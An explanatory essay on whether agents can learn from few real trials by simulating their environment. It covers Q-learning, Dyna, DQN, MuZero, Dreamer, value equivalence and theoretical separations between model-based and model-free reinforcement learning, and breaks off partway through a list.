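# Can general reasoning let a learner simulate its environment and learn from few trials?

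## What is the proposal, and what does it compare?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. It acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts what it does next. Researchers have used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go and compete with people at dozens of video games. But such programs have often needed millions of trials to learn a game that most people pick up in a few minutes. That much practice is feasible for a computer game, which can run day and night on many machines at once, but a robot arm wears out, and a hospital can't try a treatment a million times.

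One proposed remedy moves most of the practice out of the world and into a simulation that the learner builds for itself. An agent (whoever or whatever does the acting) with a general ability to reason would arrive in an unfamiliar environment and proceed as follows:

1. It forms a model of the environment from what it already knows and a few observations.
2. It simulates actions in that model and records the predicted results.
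3. It improves its behaviour on the strength of those results.
4. It checks the improved behaviour in a small number of real trials, and corrects the model where the predictions failed.

The agent may still run many trials under this plan, but nearly all of them happen inside the model and require only computation.

### Agents, environments and models

A hotel guest faces a shower with a single unmarked lever. The guest is the agent and the shower is the environment. The shower's state at any moment consists of the lever's position, the temperature at the shower head, and the temperature of the water still in the pipe. The guest feels only the water that arrives, so the observation covers only part of the state. Moving the lever is an action. Comfort is a positive reward and a scald is a negative one. The guest's policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "if the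 water is cold, push left".

Value is the reward that the agent can expect from now on, and it often differs from the reward of the moment. Lukewarm water that is about to turn hot is worth more than lukewarm water that is about to turn icy, although both feel the same. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A useful identity, the Bellman equation, follows:

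Q(s, a) = the expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

An action's value, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the next state s′. An agent that knew Q exactly would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

Model-free reinforcement learning estimates Q, or a policy, directly from experience. After each real step, the learner shifts its old estimate a little towards the sum of the reward it received and its estimate for the next state. It never predicts what the water will do. After enough mornings of cold and hot water, a guest who learned this way would push the lever in the right direction out of habit.

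Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, which predicts how the environment will behave, and uses it to choose actions or to train the policy. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrow definition of a world model as a learned function that predicts the next state from the present state and action, coupled with a predictor of the reward. A guest whose model includes an eight-second delay in the pipe can work out that waiting is better than pushing the lever further, without being scalded first. Each imagined sequence of actions and outcomes is called a rollout, and choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes is called planning.

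### What each step requires

An agent can learn a model from a few observations only if it already knows a good deal. Suppose the guest pushes the lever left and the water warms. Left may mean hot, or hot water may have been on its way regardless. To find out, the guest needs another push, chosen to distinguish the two explanations. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, point out that many world models will usually fit a finite set of data, and that an agent that relies on just one may be confidently wrong. They want a model compact enough to carry over to new situations, with an estimate of its own uncertainty so that the agent can tell where it needs more data. The model also has to cover reward, because an agent that could predict every screen of a video game still couldn't practise winning if it didn't know which screens counted as a win.

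A model used for simulation must correctly predict the results of actions the agent has not yet taken, as well as fit past data, so it must capture causes. Bengio and Hu give the example that rain makes the road wet, but hosing down the road doesn't bring rain. A model that had learned only that rain and wet roads occur together would predict that hosing the road brings rain. The predictions must also stay accurate for as many steps as the decision depends on. Each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so errors build up, which Zidan and colleagues count among the field's persistent problems.

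An agent with a perfect model of its environment still has to work out how to act. The rules of Go are few and simple, but Bengio and Hu observe that playing at champion level requires a very large neural network. A player has to search through possible moves, or learn from many simulated games which ones are worth considering. Bengio and Hu propose training a large network for this purpose on queries to the world model, which can provide as much practice as computing power allows. The improvement will not carry over to the real environment if the agent has only learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

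Real trials have to be informative enough to expose a wrong model and harmless enough to survive. The guest learns quickly from one scald, but a loss at the end of a long game provides little information on its own, because the cause could be a wrong model, a bad plan, or bad luck. An agent that cannot identify the cause has to go back to collecting many trials.

### How large the gap was

The best-known measure of the problem comes from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which presented the deep Q-network, or DQN. DQN is model-free and uses a neural network to estimate Q for every available action. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a separate network, starting from random weights, on each of 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. Each network received the screen images, the score, the number of lives left and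 the number of possible actions, but no information about what each action did.

DQN trained on 50 million frames per game, counting only the frames it saw. It saw and acted on every fourth frame, so the console ran through 200 million, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. DQN was compared with one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours. It had more than 450 times as much play as the tester and reached over 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. The 38 days don't include the runs on five of the games that the team used to choose the settings for all 49.

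These figures soon improved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a 2018 review by the Google researcher Alex Irpan, reported that DQN's successor Rainbow matched human performance, at the median over 57 games, after 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play. Irpan still considered that a lot of time for games that most humans learn within minutes. Six years later, EfficientZero V2, which learns a world model and plans with it, beat the human baseline on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post that recounts the result, adds that the system still struggles badly in some games where rewards are rare and distant. The gap has therefore closed on the average Atari score, but through models learned for one game at a time, which falls short of what is proposed.

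### Trials and computation

Sample efficiency is how little real interaction an agent needs to reach a given level of performance, and computational efficiency is how little calculation it needs. The proposal is to use more calculation so that the agent needs less real interaction, so the two should be accounted for separately. DQN already did this to a small extent. It stored its last million frames and sampled from them at random, so a single real step could contribute to many updates of the network. A world model takes this much further because it can generate experience that never happened.

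How useful this trade is depends on what one wants to know. In a reply to the LessWrong post, one commenter considers AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which trained on some 40 million games against itself. If 100 of these were enough to learn the rules and the rest could have been played inside a model, the commenter would find that interesting but would still regard the 40 million as a very important fact about the system. This seems right for comparing machine learning with the brain or estimating an electricity bill. For somebody whose robot breaks after a few hundred attempts, the number of real trials is what matters. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most future gains in sample efficiency will require more computation, so a claim that an agent "learns from few trials" is incomplete unless it also states how much computation the agent uses.

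### Three sources of a saving

A guest who gets the shower right on the second try may have done so in different ways. The guest may have prior knowledge from a hundred earlier showers that hot water arrives late. This particular lever may work backwards, and a guest who notices this after one push and predicts accordingly from then on has learned a model on the spot. The guest is planning when they use that model to work out that a small push and a short wait will bring comfort sooner than a big push and a correction.

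The Atari comparison doesn't separate these factors. The tester had years of experience with objects, movement and games, and could presumably work out what a game was about and think ahead. DQN began with random weights and had no model to plan with. The 450 to 1 ratio between the two is real, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference a better way of learning would remove.

The same dispute arises over driving, which a teenager learns in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that this comparison is unfair because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post disputes, agrees that the comparison is lopsided, but says that no generic learning algorithm known today could spend the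 equivalent of 18 years on varied virtual experience, then 30 hours at the wheel, and drive like a person. The post estimates about a 60% chance that a much enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from some two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment. Byrnes does have the right form of test, which is to give both learners the same background and see what difference remains.

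Irpan gives a cleaner example of the benefit of planning. Monte Carlo tree search, an off-the-shelf search method, easily outscores DQN on Atari if it can use the emulator, the program that imitates the console. It tries out many continuations from the current position and concentrates on those that score well. It has learned nothing about the game, and its whole advantage comes from planning with a perfect model that it was given. Irpan calls the comparison unfair. It also raises the question of what counts as a real trial, since every step of the search is a step of the same game that DQN had to learn from. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no emulator and must first build one.

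Prior knowledge and model learning also interact. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, Young (2024) shows by theory and experiment that methods that learn a world model can make better use of some prior knowledge of the world's structure than methods that learn values directly. This knowledge is very general, for instance that a present action does not influence the past. Because of this interaction, the savings in trials do not simply add up, and an experiment that credits one source has to hold the other two fixed. Sample efficiency also counts trials only from the first contact with the new environment, so it leaves out the years of childhood or trillions of words of text that went into acquiring the prior knowledge.

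### Where the idea comes from

The idea that an animal might try out actions internally is older than the computer programs that attempt it. In a 1943 book, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world on which they test hypotheses before acting, as the newspaper Mint recounted in 2026. In 1948, the American psychologist Edward Tolman described rats that had wandered through a maze for days without finding food, in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Once food appeared, they soon ran the maze about as well as rats that had found food there from the start. Tolman inferred that they had already been learning the layout without a reward, forming a "cognitive map", which would now be called a model.

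Computer scientists later designed learning systems around the idea. Zidan and colleagues trace the term "world model" to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Richard Sutton's 1991 system, Dyna, trained an agent on both real and simulated steps. In 2018, Irpan wrote of model-based learning that "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how." He expected a good model to transfer to new tasks and provide simulated experience, and he had seen model-based methods learn from fewer samples. But the model itself was hard to learn. His impression was that this sometimes worked when a few numbers described the state, but was usually too hard when the input was images. He listed good priors and transfer from earlier tasks as separate remedies.

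Most of the systems that have since fulfilled Irpan's hope learn a separate model for each task. The agent collects data in one game, trains a network to predict that game, and starts again with the next. The proposal is for a single ability that would produce a model of any environment the agent encounters, early enough to help in the first few trials. Its closest published statement is *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), which uses the term "world model induction" for inferring the hidden rules and causes of an unfamiliar environment during limited interaction that the agent itself directs. The paper draws the idea from research on human cognition and proposes testing machines on games that are new to them. It describes what success would look like but does not claim that any machine has achieved it.

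Opinions differ on where such an ability would come from. Bengio and Hu would build the world model and the machinery that reasons with it as separate parts. According to Mint, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training a large language model already amounts to learning a world model. If so, a language model that reasons in writing might need no new part. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that the reinforcement learning that produces such reasoning models is model-free, meaning that it improves them on attempts they have actually made, without a learned model of the environment to practice in. If these models can simulate a new environment, they learned to do so without any training step designed to teach it.

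## How does an agent learn from trials it only simulates?

A simulated trial helps an agent only if it changes what the agent later does in the real environment. The simplest approach is for the agent to learn from simulated trials exactly as it learns from real ones. A model-free learner already has a rule for improving its value estimates after each real step, and it can apply the same rule to steps generated by a world model.

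### The same formula for real and simulated steps

The best-known such rule is Q-learning, which DQN also uses. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then revises its estimate of what the action was worth:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the action's value as estimated from this step and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to its previous estimate. The formula is the same whether r and s′ come from the real environment or from a model.

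Dyna, the design by Richard Sutton mentioned earlier, relies on this. One version, which Sutton (1990) described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* under the name Dyna-Q, repeats the following loop:

1. The agent takes an action in the real environment, usually the one with the highest Q and occasionally a random one.
2. It applies the formula to the real transition.
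3. It records the transition in its model: in state s, action a led to reward r and state s′.
4. It picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the result in the model, and applies the formula again. It does this n times before its next real action.

With n = 0, the agent never uses its model, and Dyna-Q becomes ordinary Q-learning. Researchers can therefore vary n to change the amount of simulation without changing anything else about the learner.

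### One reward in a maze

Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning does this in a small maze, an example that *Planning, Learning & Acting* (2019), a university course worksheet, reprints. The maze has 47 cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if an obstacle or the edge blocks the way. Every step earns a reward of zero except the step into the goal, which earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent then goes back to the start. The shortest route takes 14 steps. All values start at zero, α is 0.1, γ is 0.95, and the agent makes a random move one time in ten. The results are averages over 30 runs:

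| Simulated steps per real step (n) | Episodes needed for near-optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | about 3 |

In the first episode, the agent wanders for about 1,700 steps before it finds the goal. Until then, every reward and every estimate is zero, so neither real nor simulated updates change the estimates. Only the last step earns a reward, which raises the estimated value of that step from 0 to 0.1, so by the end of the episode the agent has learned what to do in only one cell.

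Without simulation, the agent starts the second episode knowing almost as little as it did at the start of the first. It wanders until it enters the cell next to the goal, where one action is now worth 0.1. The value of the step that brought it there rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. The step before that usually gains nothing, because when the agent took it, every action in the next cell was still worth 0. Nonzero values therefore spread back by about one cell per episode and take some 14 episodes to reach the start. The agent needs more episodes after that to settle on a good route.

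With 50 simulated steps per real step, the values spread while the agent is still wandering near the start. The model holds at most 188 pairs of cell and action, so the random draws sample any particular pair about once every four real steps. When a draw picks the second-to-last step of the route, that step's value rises to 0.0095. A later draw raises the third-to-last step to about 0.0009, and so on back towards the start. These values are tiny, but they are enough to guide the agent because the alternatives are worth zero. At roughly four real steps for each step of the route, the reward's influence would cover the remaining 13 in about 50 real steps. In Sutton and Barto's runs, the learned route extended almost back to the start by the end of the second episode.

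The comparison is somewhat unfair to model-free learning. This form of Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time. Other model-free methods would have learned much more from the first success, because they credit several earlier actions, for example the last ten, as soon as a reward arrives.

Dyna-Q's model is also limited to a table of what happened, which the agent consults only about actions it has already tried. In a maze where an action always has the same result, this amounts to replaying memories, much as DQN did with its stored frames. The agent makes fuller use of its past experience but never has to predict the result of an action it hasn't taken, so the maze doesn't test the kind of prediction the proposal depends on.

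### Planning when a decision is due

Dyna uses its model in the background, to improve estimates for the whole maze. An agent can also wait until it has to act and then use the model for that one decision:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It runs rollouts in the model, each starting from that state with a different sequence of actions.
3. It adds up the predicted rewards of each rollout, and adds an estimate of the value of the state where the rollout stops.
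4. It takes the first action of the best rollout in the real environment.
5. It observes what actually happens and plans again from there.

The hotel guest under cold water scores each moment of cold as −1, each scald as −5 and each moment of comfort as +1. The guest imagines three plans. Pushing the lever hard, waiting and then pulling it back should bring cold, a scald and then comfort, for a total of −5. A gentle push and two waits should bring cold, cold and comfort, for −1. Doing nothing should bring three moments of cold, for −3. The guest chooses the second plan but carries out only the gentle push before planning again. If the water is hotter than expected, the new planning starts from that temperature, so the guest doesn't carry out the rest of a plan based on a wrong prediction.

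Even the small maze, with four actions and 14 steps, allows about 268 million possible plans, so a planner has to skip most of them. It can stop rollouts early and follow up only the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which beat DQN on Atari when it could search using the emulator, does both.

MuZero, a DeepMind program, runs this kind of search inside a model it has learned (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It runs a new search for every decision, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and favours the actions that the search visited most often. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even when MuZero had up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. In Atari games, more search helped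 only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well there even when it did no real search and just followed its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate in Atari games and that the policy network had already learned to choose the actions that searching would find.

MuZero learns from simulated trials by training its policy network to choose the moves its search selected, so that the next search starts from better guesses. When the team replaced this training with model-free Q-learning on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, using an otherwise similar network that did no search, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned an effective policy for the game with as few as six simulations per move during training, fewer than the number of available actions. In that game, then, much of the benefit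 of planning came from using its results to train the policy.

### Training the policy in imagination

A third kind of agent learns its policy from simulated rollouts alone, but still needs real trials to train its world model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside an environment generated by its world model, then transferred the policy to the actual game.

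Their agent has three parts. The first compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, 32 of them in a car-racing game. The second, a recurrent network, carries a memory from step to step and predicts the next list from the current list, the memory and the action. Because many environments involve chance, it outputs a range of possible next lists with their probabilities. The third, the controller, chooses the actions. It is deliberately tiny, with 867 adjustable numbers in the racing game compared with more than 4 million in the first part. An evolutionary method trains the controller by running many variants and producing new ones from those that score best.

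The racing experiment didn't use imagined trials for training. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random, used them to train the first two parts, and then trained the controller in the real game. A controller that received only the compressed frame averaged 632 points. One that also received the predicting network's memory averaged 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Neither controller ran rollouts. A network trained to predict the next frame has to track things such as speed and direction, which are useful for steering. A world model can therefore improve behaviour even if the agent never simulates anything with it.

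The training in imagination used a version of the shooting game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can. The reward is survival time, so the model also has to predict when the agent dies. The controller trained only in games the model generated. Ha and Schmidhuber made these games noisier than the model's best guess, because the controller could otherwise learn to exploit the model's errors.

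Random play collects enough data in a game where fireballs arrive by themselves. It would be of little use where the interesting situations come only after a long series of correct moves, because a model can't learn about situations the agent never reaches. An agent can overcome this by alternating between practising in imagination and using its improved policy to collect new real experience to train the model on.

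The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series, which began with *Dream to Control* (2019). Dreamer's world model keeps a compressed state of the environment. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, distinguishes two estimates of that state. During training, the model makes one estimate with the current observation and one without it, and learns to make the second predict the first. When it simulates a trial, the model uses only the second estimate, so it can predict one state after another without new input from the environment.

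Each imagined rollout starts from a state that the agent was really in at some point. From there, the policy (called the actor) chooses actions, and the model predicts the next states and the rewards. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state, so that a rollout can stop after a limited number of steps and still take account of later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for these values:

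V(t) = r(t) + γ · [ (1 − λ) · v(t+1) + λ · V(t+1) ]

Here r(t) is the predicted reward, v(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the next state, and V(t+1) is the same target computed one step later. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rollout gets relative to the critic. With λ = 0, the target covers only one step ahead, as in Q-learning. With λ = 1, it adds up all the predicted rewards and uses the critic's estimate only at the end of the rollout.

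Suppose an imagined rollout in the maze follows the 14-step route to the goal while the critic's value for every cell is still zero. With λ = 0, only the last step gets a positive target. With λ = 0.95 and the maze's γ of 0.95, every step gets one, and the first step's target is about 0.26.

Dreamer can also use its model to estimate how a slightly different action would have turned out, whereas a real trial gives only the result of the action taken. Because the model is a neural network, the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted states and, through them, the later rewards. *Dream to Control* describes how the agent uses this calculation to adjust its policy in the direction that raises the predicted reward. For a robot arm that can move by any amount, the calculation is much more informative than a single score at the end of an attempt.

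### What the model has to predict

A world model can predict the next observation, such as the next screen of a video game. Its predictions are easy to check against what happens, and it can learn from every frame, even without rewards. But most of a screen is irrelevant to choosing an action. A model that has to predict every pixel correctly uses computation on clouds and scenery, and Schrittwieser and colleagues consider planning at the pixel level too computationally demanding for large problems.

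Dreamer predicts a compressed state instead. Its second version doesn't generate images while it trains the policy, so it can simulate 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). Predicting a compressed state saves computation, but the state may still contain a lot of irrelevant detail if the model has to be able to reconstruct the full image from it. Zidan and colleagues also list designs that predict a learned description of the next observation without reconstructing the image.

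MuZero's model predicts only what its search uses. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs a reward and a new hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (which moves look promising) and a value. To train these networks, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the actions it took into the model for five steps, and compares the predictions with the rewards it received, the values it later arrived at, and the moves its search preferred. The hidden state can represent the game in any way that yields good predictions of these three quantities, even if a Go board couldn't be redrawn from it.

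Such a model can be wrong about almost everything and still be good to plan with. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this idea exact. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every state. The Bellman update for π turns v into a new function, whose value in state s is

the expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ] when π chooses the action in s.

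Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. If one of the models is the real environment, planning with the other gives the same values, as long as the planning uses only those policies and functions.

Suppose a lamp in the maze flickers at random and has no effect on the agent. A model that leaves out the lamp is value equivalent to the real maze for all functions that ignore the lamp. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this as the main advantage, since older methods learn a model without considering how it will be used and may model such details needlessly. Now suppose two cells are five steps from the goal and the model confuses them, predicting that a move leads to the left cell when it really leads to the right one. If every function under consideration gives the two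 cells the same value, the mistake changes no update and the model still counts as equivalent. But if somebody moves the goal next to the left cell, the model will send the agent to the wrong cell.

Each additional policy or function is another condition the model must meet, so fewer models qualify, and those that do have less room for error. Suppose the functions include one that is zero everywhere and, for every state, one that is 1 in that state and zero elsewhere. To meet the condition for the zero function, the model must predict the right expected reward. To meet the conditions for the others, it must also predict the right probability of arriving in each state. If the policies also cover every action, the model must reproduce all of the environment's expected rewards and transition probabilities.

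Grimm argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it for whatever helps it to plan. This is persuasive for an agent that will play one game for a long time, but an agent new to an environment may not yet know what earns a reward. It has few rewards to learn from, but it can learn something about how things move from every frame. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model in their racing experiment without any information about reward. A model of that kind can also remain useful when the goal changes, whereas a model fitted only to the values of one task is not guaranteed to help with the next. The proposal seems to need a model between these two, one that leaves out the scenery but includes more than the current task requires.

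### What the agent pays for fewer trials

Kaelbling (1996), in *Dyna*, gives both sides of the account for a larger maze of 3,277 cells. The table gives the real steps each method took before it settled on its final behaviour, the number of times it updated a value, and how many updates that makes per real step:

| Method | Real steps | Updates | Updates per real step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 531,000 | 531,000 | 1 |
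| Dyna | 62,000 | 3,055,000 | about 49 |
| Prioritized sweeping | 28,000 | 1,010,000 | about 36 |

Dyna needed less than an eighth as many real steps as Q-learning but almost six times as many updates, or about five extra updates for every real step it saved. That trade is worthwhile for a robot, but in a computer maze a real step takes hardly more time than an update, so Q-learning may well finish first.

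Prioritized sweeping, a variant of Dyna, reduces the extra computation needed to save each real step by choosing its simulated steps more carefully. Most of Dyna's random draws land on parts of the maze where nothing has changed, so the update has no effect. Prioritized sweeping keeps a list of the updates that would change a value most, and when a value changes, it works backwards to the steps that lead there. It needed only about one extra update for each real step it saved.

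MuZero makes the same exchange on a much larger scale. Its main Atari version trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play, so learning a model and planning with it doesn't by itself let an agent learn from little play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, searches old recordings again with its latest networks to get better training targets without new play. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained this version on 200 million frames per game, a hundredth as many. Its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 2,041% for the main version and 431% for the best model-free program trained on the same number of frames as Reanalyze.

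However, more computation cannot reduce the number of real trials indefinitely. The larger maze has about 13,000 pairs of cell and action, and prioritized sweeping took 28,000 real steps, or little more than two for each pair. An agent whose model is a table has to try an action in a cell to learn its result, no matter how many steps it simulates. A person in the same maze would try "north" a few times and then assume that it works the same way everywhere. The agent would have to make the same kind of guess to need far fewer than 28,000 real steps.

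## When does a model save real trials, and when does it not?

An agent that assumes "north" works the same way everywhere in a maze can skip thousands of real trials. But if the assumption fails in one corner, simulation can't reveal the error, because every simulated step relies on it.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines planning as using more computation, but no new data, to improve an algorithm's predictions or behaviour. It reserves "learning" for updates that depend on new experience. A simulated trial is planning in this sense, because its outcome follows from the model, which contains only what the agent already knew or has observed. A hotel guest who has no idea whether pushing a tap's lever left gives hot water can imagine a thousand pushes, with hot water in about half of them, but would learn more from one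 real push and a short wait.

Simulation can save many real trials because agents rarely know everything that follows from what they know. For example, an agent can know the rules of Go without knowing which moves are good, and simulated games can help it find out. But the agent needs a real trial to learn a fact about the environment that doesn't follow from what it already knows. Reasoning can at most help it choose a trial that will reveal a lot.

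### Six trials or sixty-three

Suppose an environment follows one of 64 equally likely rules, and each real trial has a yes-or-no result. If the agent can always find a trial for which half of the remaining rules predict yes and half predict no, each result halves the number of possible rules, so six trials identify the right one. No method can guarantee identifying it in fewer, because five yes-or-no results have only 32 possible combinations.

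An agent that tests one rule at a time usually gets a negative result, which eliminates only one candidate. It needs about 32 trials on average and 63 at worst.

To find a trial that halves the list, the agent can run every candidate rule on every available trial. With 100 possible trials, that makes 6,400 simulated results before the first real one. The agent can use these results to see where the rules disagree, but they don't make any rule more likely.

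Both agents start from the same list of rules, which is prior knowledge, and cross off rules in the same way, so the difference between 6 and 63 trials comes entirely from planning which trial to make. The list may help more than the planning does, but if the true rule isn't on it, six trials can leave the agent with a wrong rule that fits everything it has seen.

The environment must also offer trials that can rule out many candidate models at once. For example, a lock might have six switches, each up or down, and open for only one of the 64 settings. Each failed attempt rules out only one setting, so even a perfect reasoner may need 63 attempts to learn the right one. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result for a problem where the right sequence of actions makes a final reward only slightly more likely. Every algorithm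 needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if it starts with a complete list of candidate models.

If each switch has a light beside it that turns red when the switch is wrong, a single failed attempt reveals the whole setting, because the lights show the agent which of the six switches are wrong.

### Which learners can use the lights?

Sun and colleagues use essentially this lock to separate model-based from model-free learning. Their agent sets the switches one after another, and a lock with 30 switches has over a billion settings. The final state marks each wrong switch, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if there are no marks and 0 otherwise. An episode has H steps, where H is the number of switches plus two. They prove that a model-based algorithm will very probably find a near-optimal policy within a number of episodes that grows only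 as a fixed power of H. For a model-free algorithm, the number has to grow like 2 to the power H. With fewer episodes, on some lock the algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy more than half a point worse than the best.

The result depends on what counts as model-free. Sun and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one that has no direct access to states, only to the values that a given set of functions assigns to them. For the theorem, this set contains the optimal Q function and the optimal policy of every candidate lock. All of these Q functions assign zero to every failed attempt, so the algorithm can't use the lights to distinguish an attempt with one wrong switch from an attempt with six.

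DQN, by contrast, receives the whole screen. Sun and colleagues argue that Q-learning and similar methods still fit their definition because they can compute their updates from function values alone. But the relevant set would then include every function the network can represent, and their values together would reveal the state. Sun and colleagues themselves show that adding functions that respond to individual marks lets a model-free algorithm read the lights, so that it needs only a constant number of episodes, however long the lock. For six switches, this addition makes the set 19 times as large. When states are few enough to list in a table, the definition excludes no algorithm.

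The theorem therefore identifies a weakness that DQN has in practice, but it does not prove that DQN would need 2 to the power H episodes. The Q-learning formula uses only the reward and the estimated value of the next state from each step. In a failed attempt both are zero or close to it, so the agent learns almost nothing from which lights came on.

The model-based algorithm also gets considerable help, because it is given the reward rule and the fact that each light depends only on its own switch. Its list of models has to include the true one, which is a stronger requirement than having the right value function on a list. The theorem covers only the number of episodes, not computation, and Sun and colleagues see no obvious way to run their general algorithm efficiently.

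### What a learner misses if it looks only at values

Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point without having to define model-free algorithms. They consider a class of possible worlds in which chance plays no part and the reward rule is known, together with a set D of recorded steps. An agent can use D in two ways to narrow down the possible optimal Q functions:

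- **Through values:** it keeps every candidate Q function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded steps. Call the result B(D).
- **Through models:** it keeps every candidate world that agrees with the recorded steps, and works out the optimal Q function of each. Call the result M(D).

According to the theorem, M(D) is always a subset of B(D) and is strictly smaller for some worlds and data. The two sets are equal if the class contains every possible table of transitions.

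The example in their proof has two lamps and a countdown. The agent earns a reward only if both lamps are on when the countdown ends. It has three actions and knows that neither lamp affects the other. It also has six recorded steps, which show each action once with both lamps off and once with both on. From these steps it can work out the whole model, in which one action toggles the first lamp, another toggles the second, and the third does nothing. An agent that uses models then knows how to earn the reward.

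But all six steps took place early in the countdown, and none earned a reward. A Q function that predicts zero for every action until the countdown has run out satisfies the Bellman equation on all six, because the current value, the reward and the next value are all zero. An agent that relies on value estimates can't rule this function out and has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Young and colleagues also ran experiments, because real networks don't work through lists of candidates. In one, an agent had to reach the corner of a three-by-three maze. Every learner got all possible steps from mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from mazes with two. All of them learned their behaviour with DQN. One trained on the recorded steps, and the others trained on one-step or ten-step rollouts that a learned model generated from recorded states. A learner failed if most of its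 30 runs chose a wrong action in any cell of a two-wall maze.

| Data from the two-wall mazes | Recorded steps only | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible steps | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Only the steps along the path to the goal | failed | succeeded | succeeded |
| Only steps from the farthest cell | failed | failed | succeeded |
| None | failed | failed | failed |

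In the second row, the recordings contain the right move for each cell on the path but not the alternatives. In one cell, for example, the agent had to go right, although going up was better in every one-wall maze. DQN carried the old preference over to the new maze. The world model carried over a simpler rule, that a move into a free cell works and a move into a wall doesn't, so it could simulate the moves missing from the recordings. In the last row, no rollout started in a two-wall maze, so even a good model generated no practice there. Young and colleagues note that an agent that planned when choosing each move could have used the same model.

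Young and colleagues also tested agents that collected their own data, with each update using the same number of steps, whether real or imagined. In random mazes and in a grid where the agent had to switch on every button, a simple learned model did better than stored experience once the problems became complex enough, and its lead was larger when real steps were scarce. In an open grid where the agent saw only an arbitrary label for each cell, the model fell further behind as the grid grew, because there was no general rule to learn and it could at best memorise what was already in the stored experience. They chose the mazes and the button grid because they expected models to do well there, and the agents occasionally reached a rewarding state by chance, which made the reward easy to discover. The results therefore show that the advantage exists under favourable conditions, but not how common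 those conditions are.

A learned model's errors can help an agent learn, though it would be unwise to rely on this. In a game with nine pipes, the agent earns a reward only if signals reach the ends of all nine at once, and random play has about one chance in 387 million of choosing the right sequence. Unexpectedly, some learned models were better for training than a perfect simulator of the harder versions of this game. They wrongly predicted a small reward for getting most of the signals to the end, so the agent could improve step by step.

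These findings are also relevant to MuZero, whose model predicts only rewards, values and promising moves. Young and colleagues doubt that such a model provides the full benefit, because it learns little about how the world works from a step that changes no value.

### Running a model forward is not always enough

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*, extended the argument to agents that do have a model. In their family of problems, chance sends the agent down one of two branches. On the first, its actions have no effect, and it reaches a rewarding state one time in three. The second is a lock that opens with a hidden sequence of binary actions, and the final state shows which of the agent's actions were right. If all were right, the agent ends in the same rewarding state as on the first branch.

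A method that can solve this efficiently works as follows:

1. It acts at random for a number of episodes and notes a final state that earned a reward.
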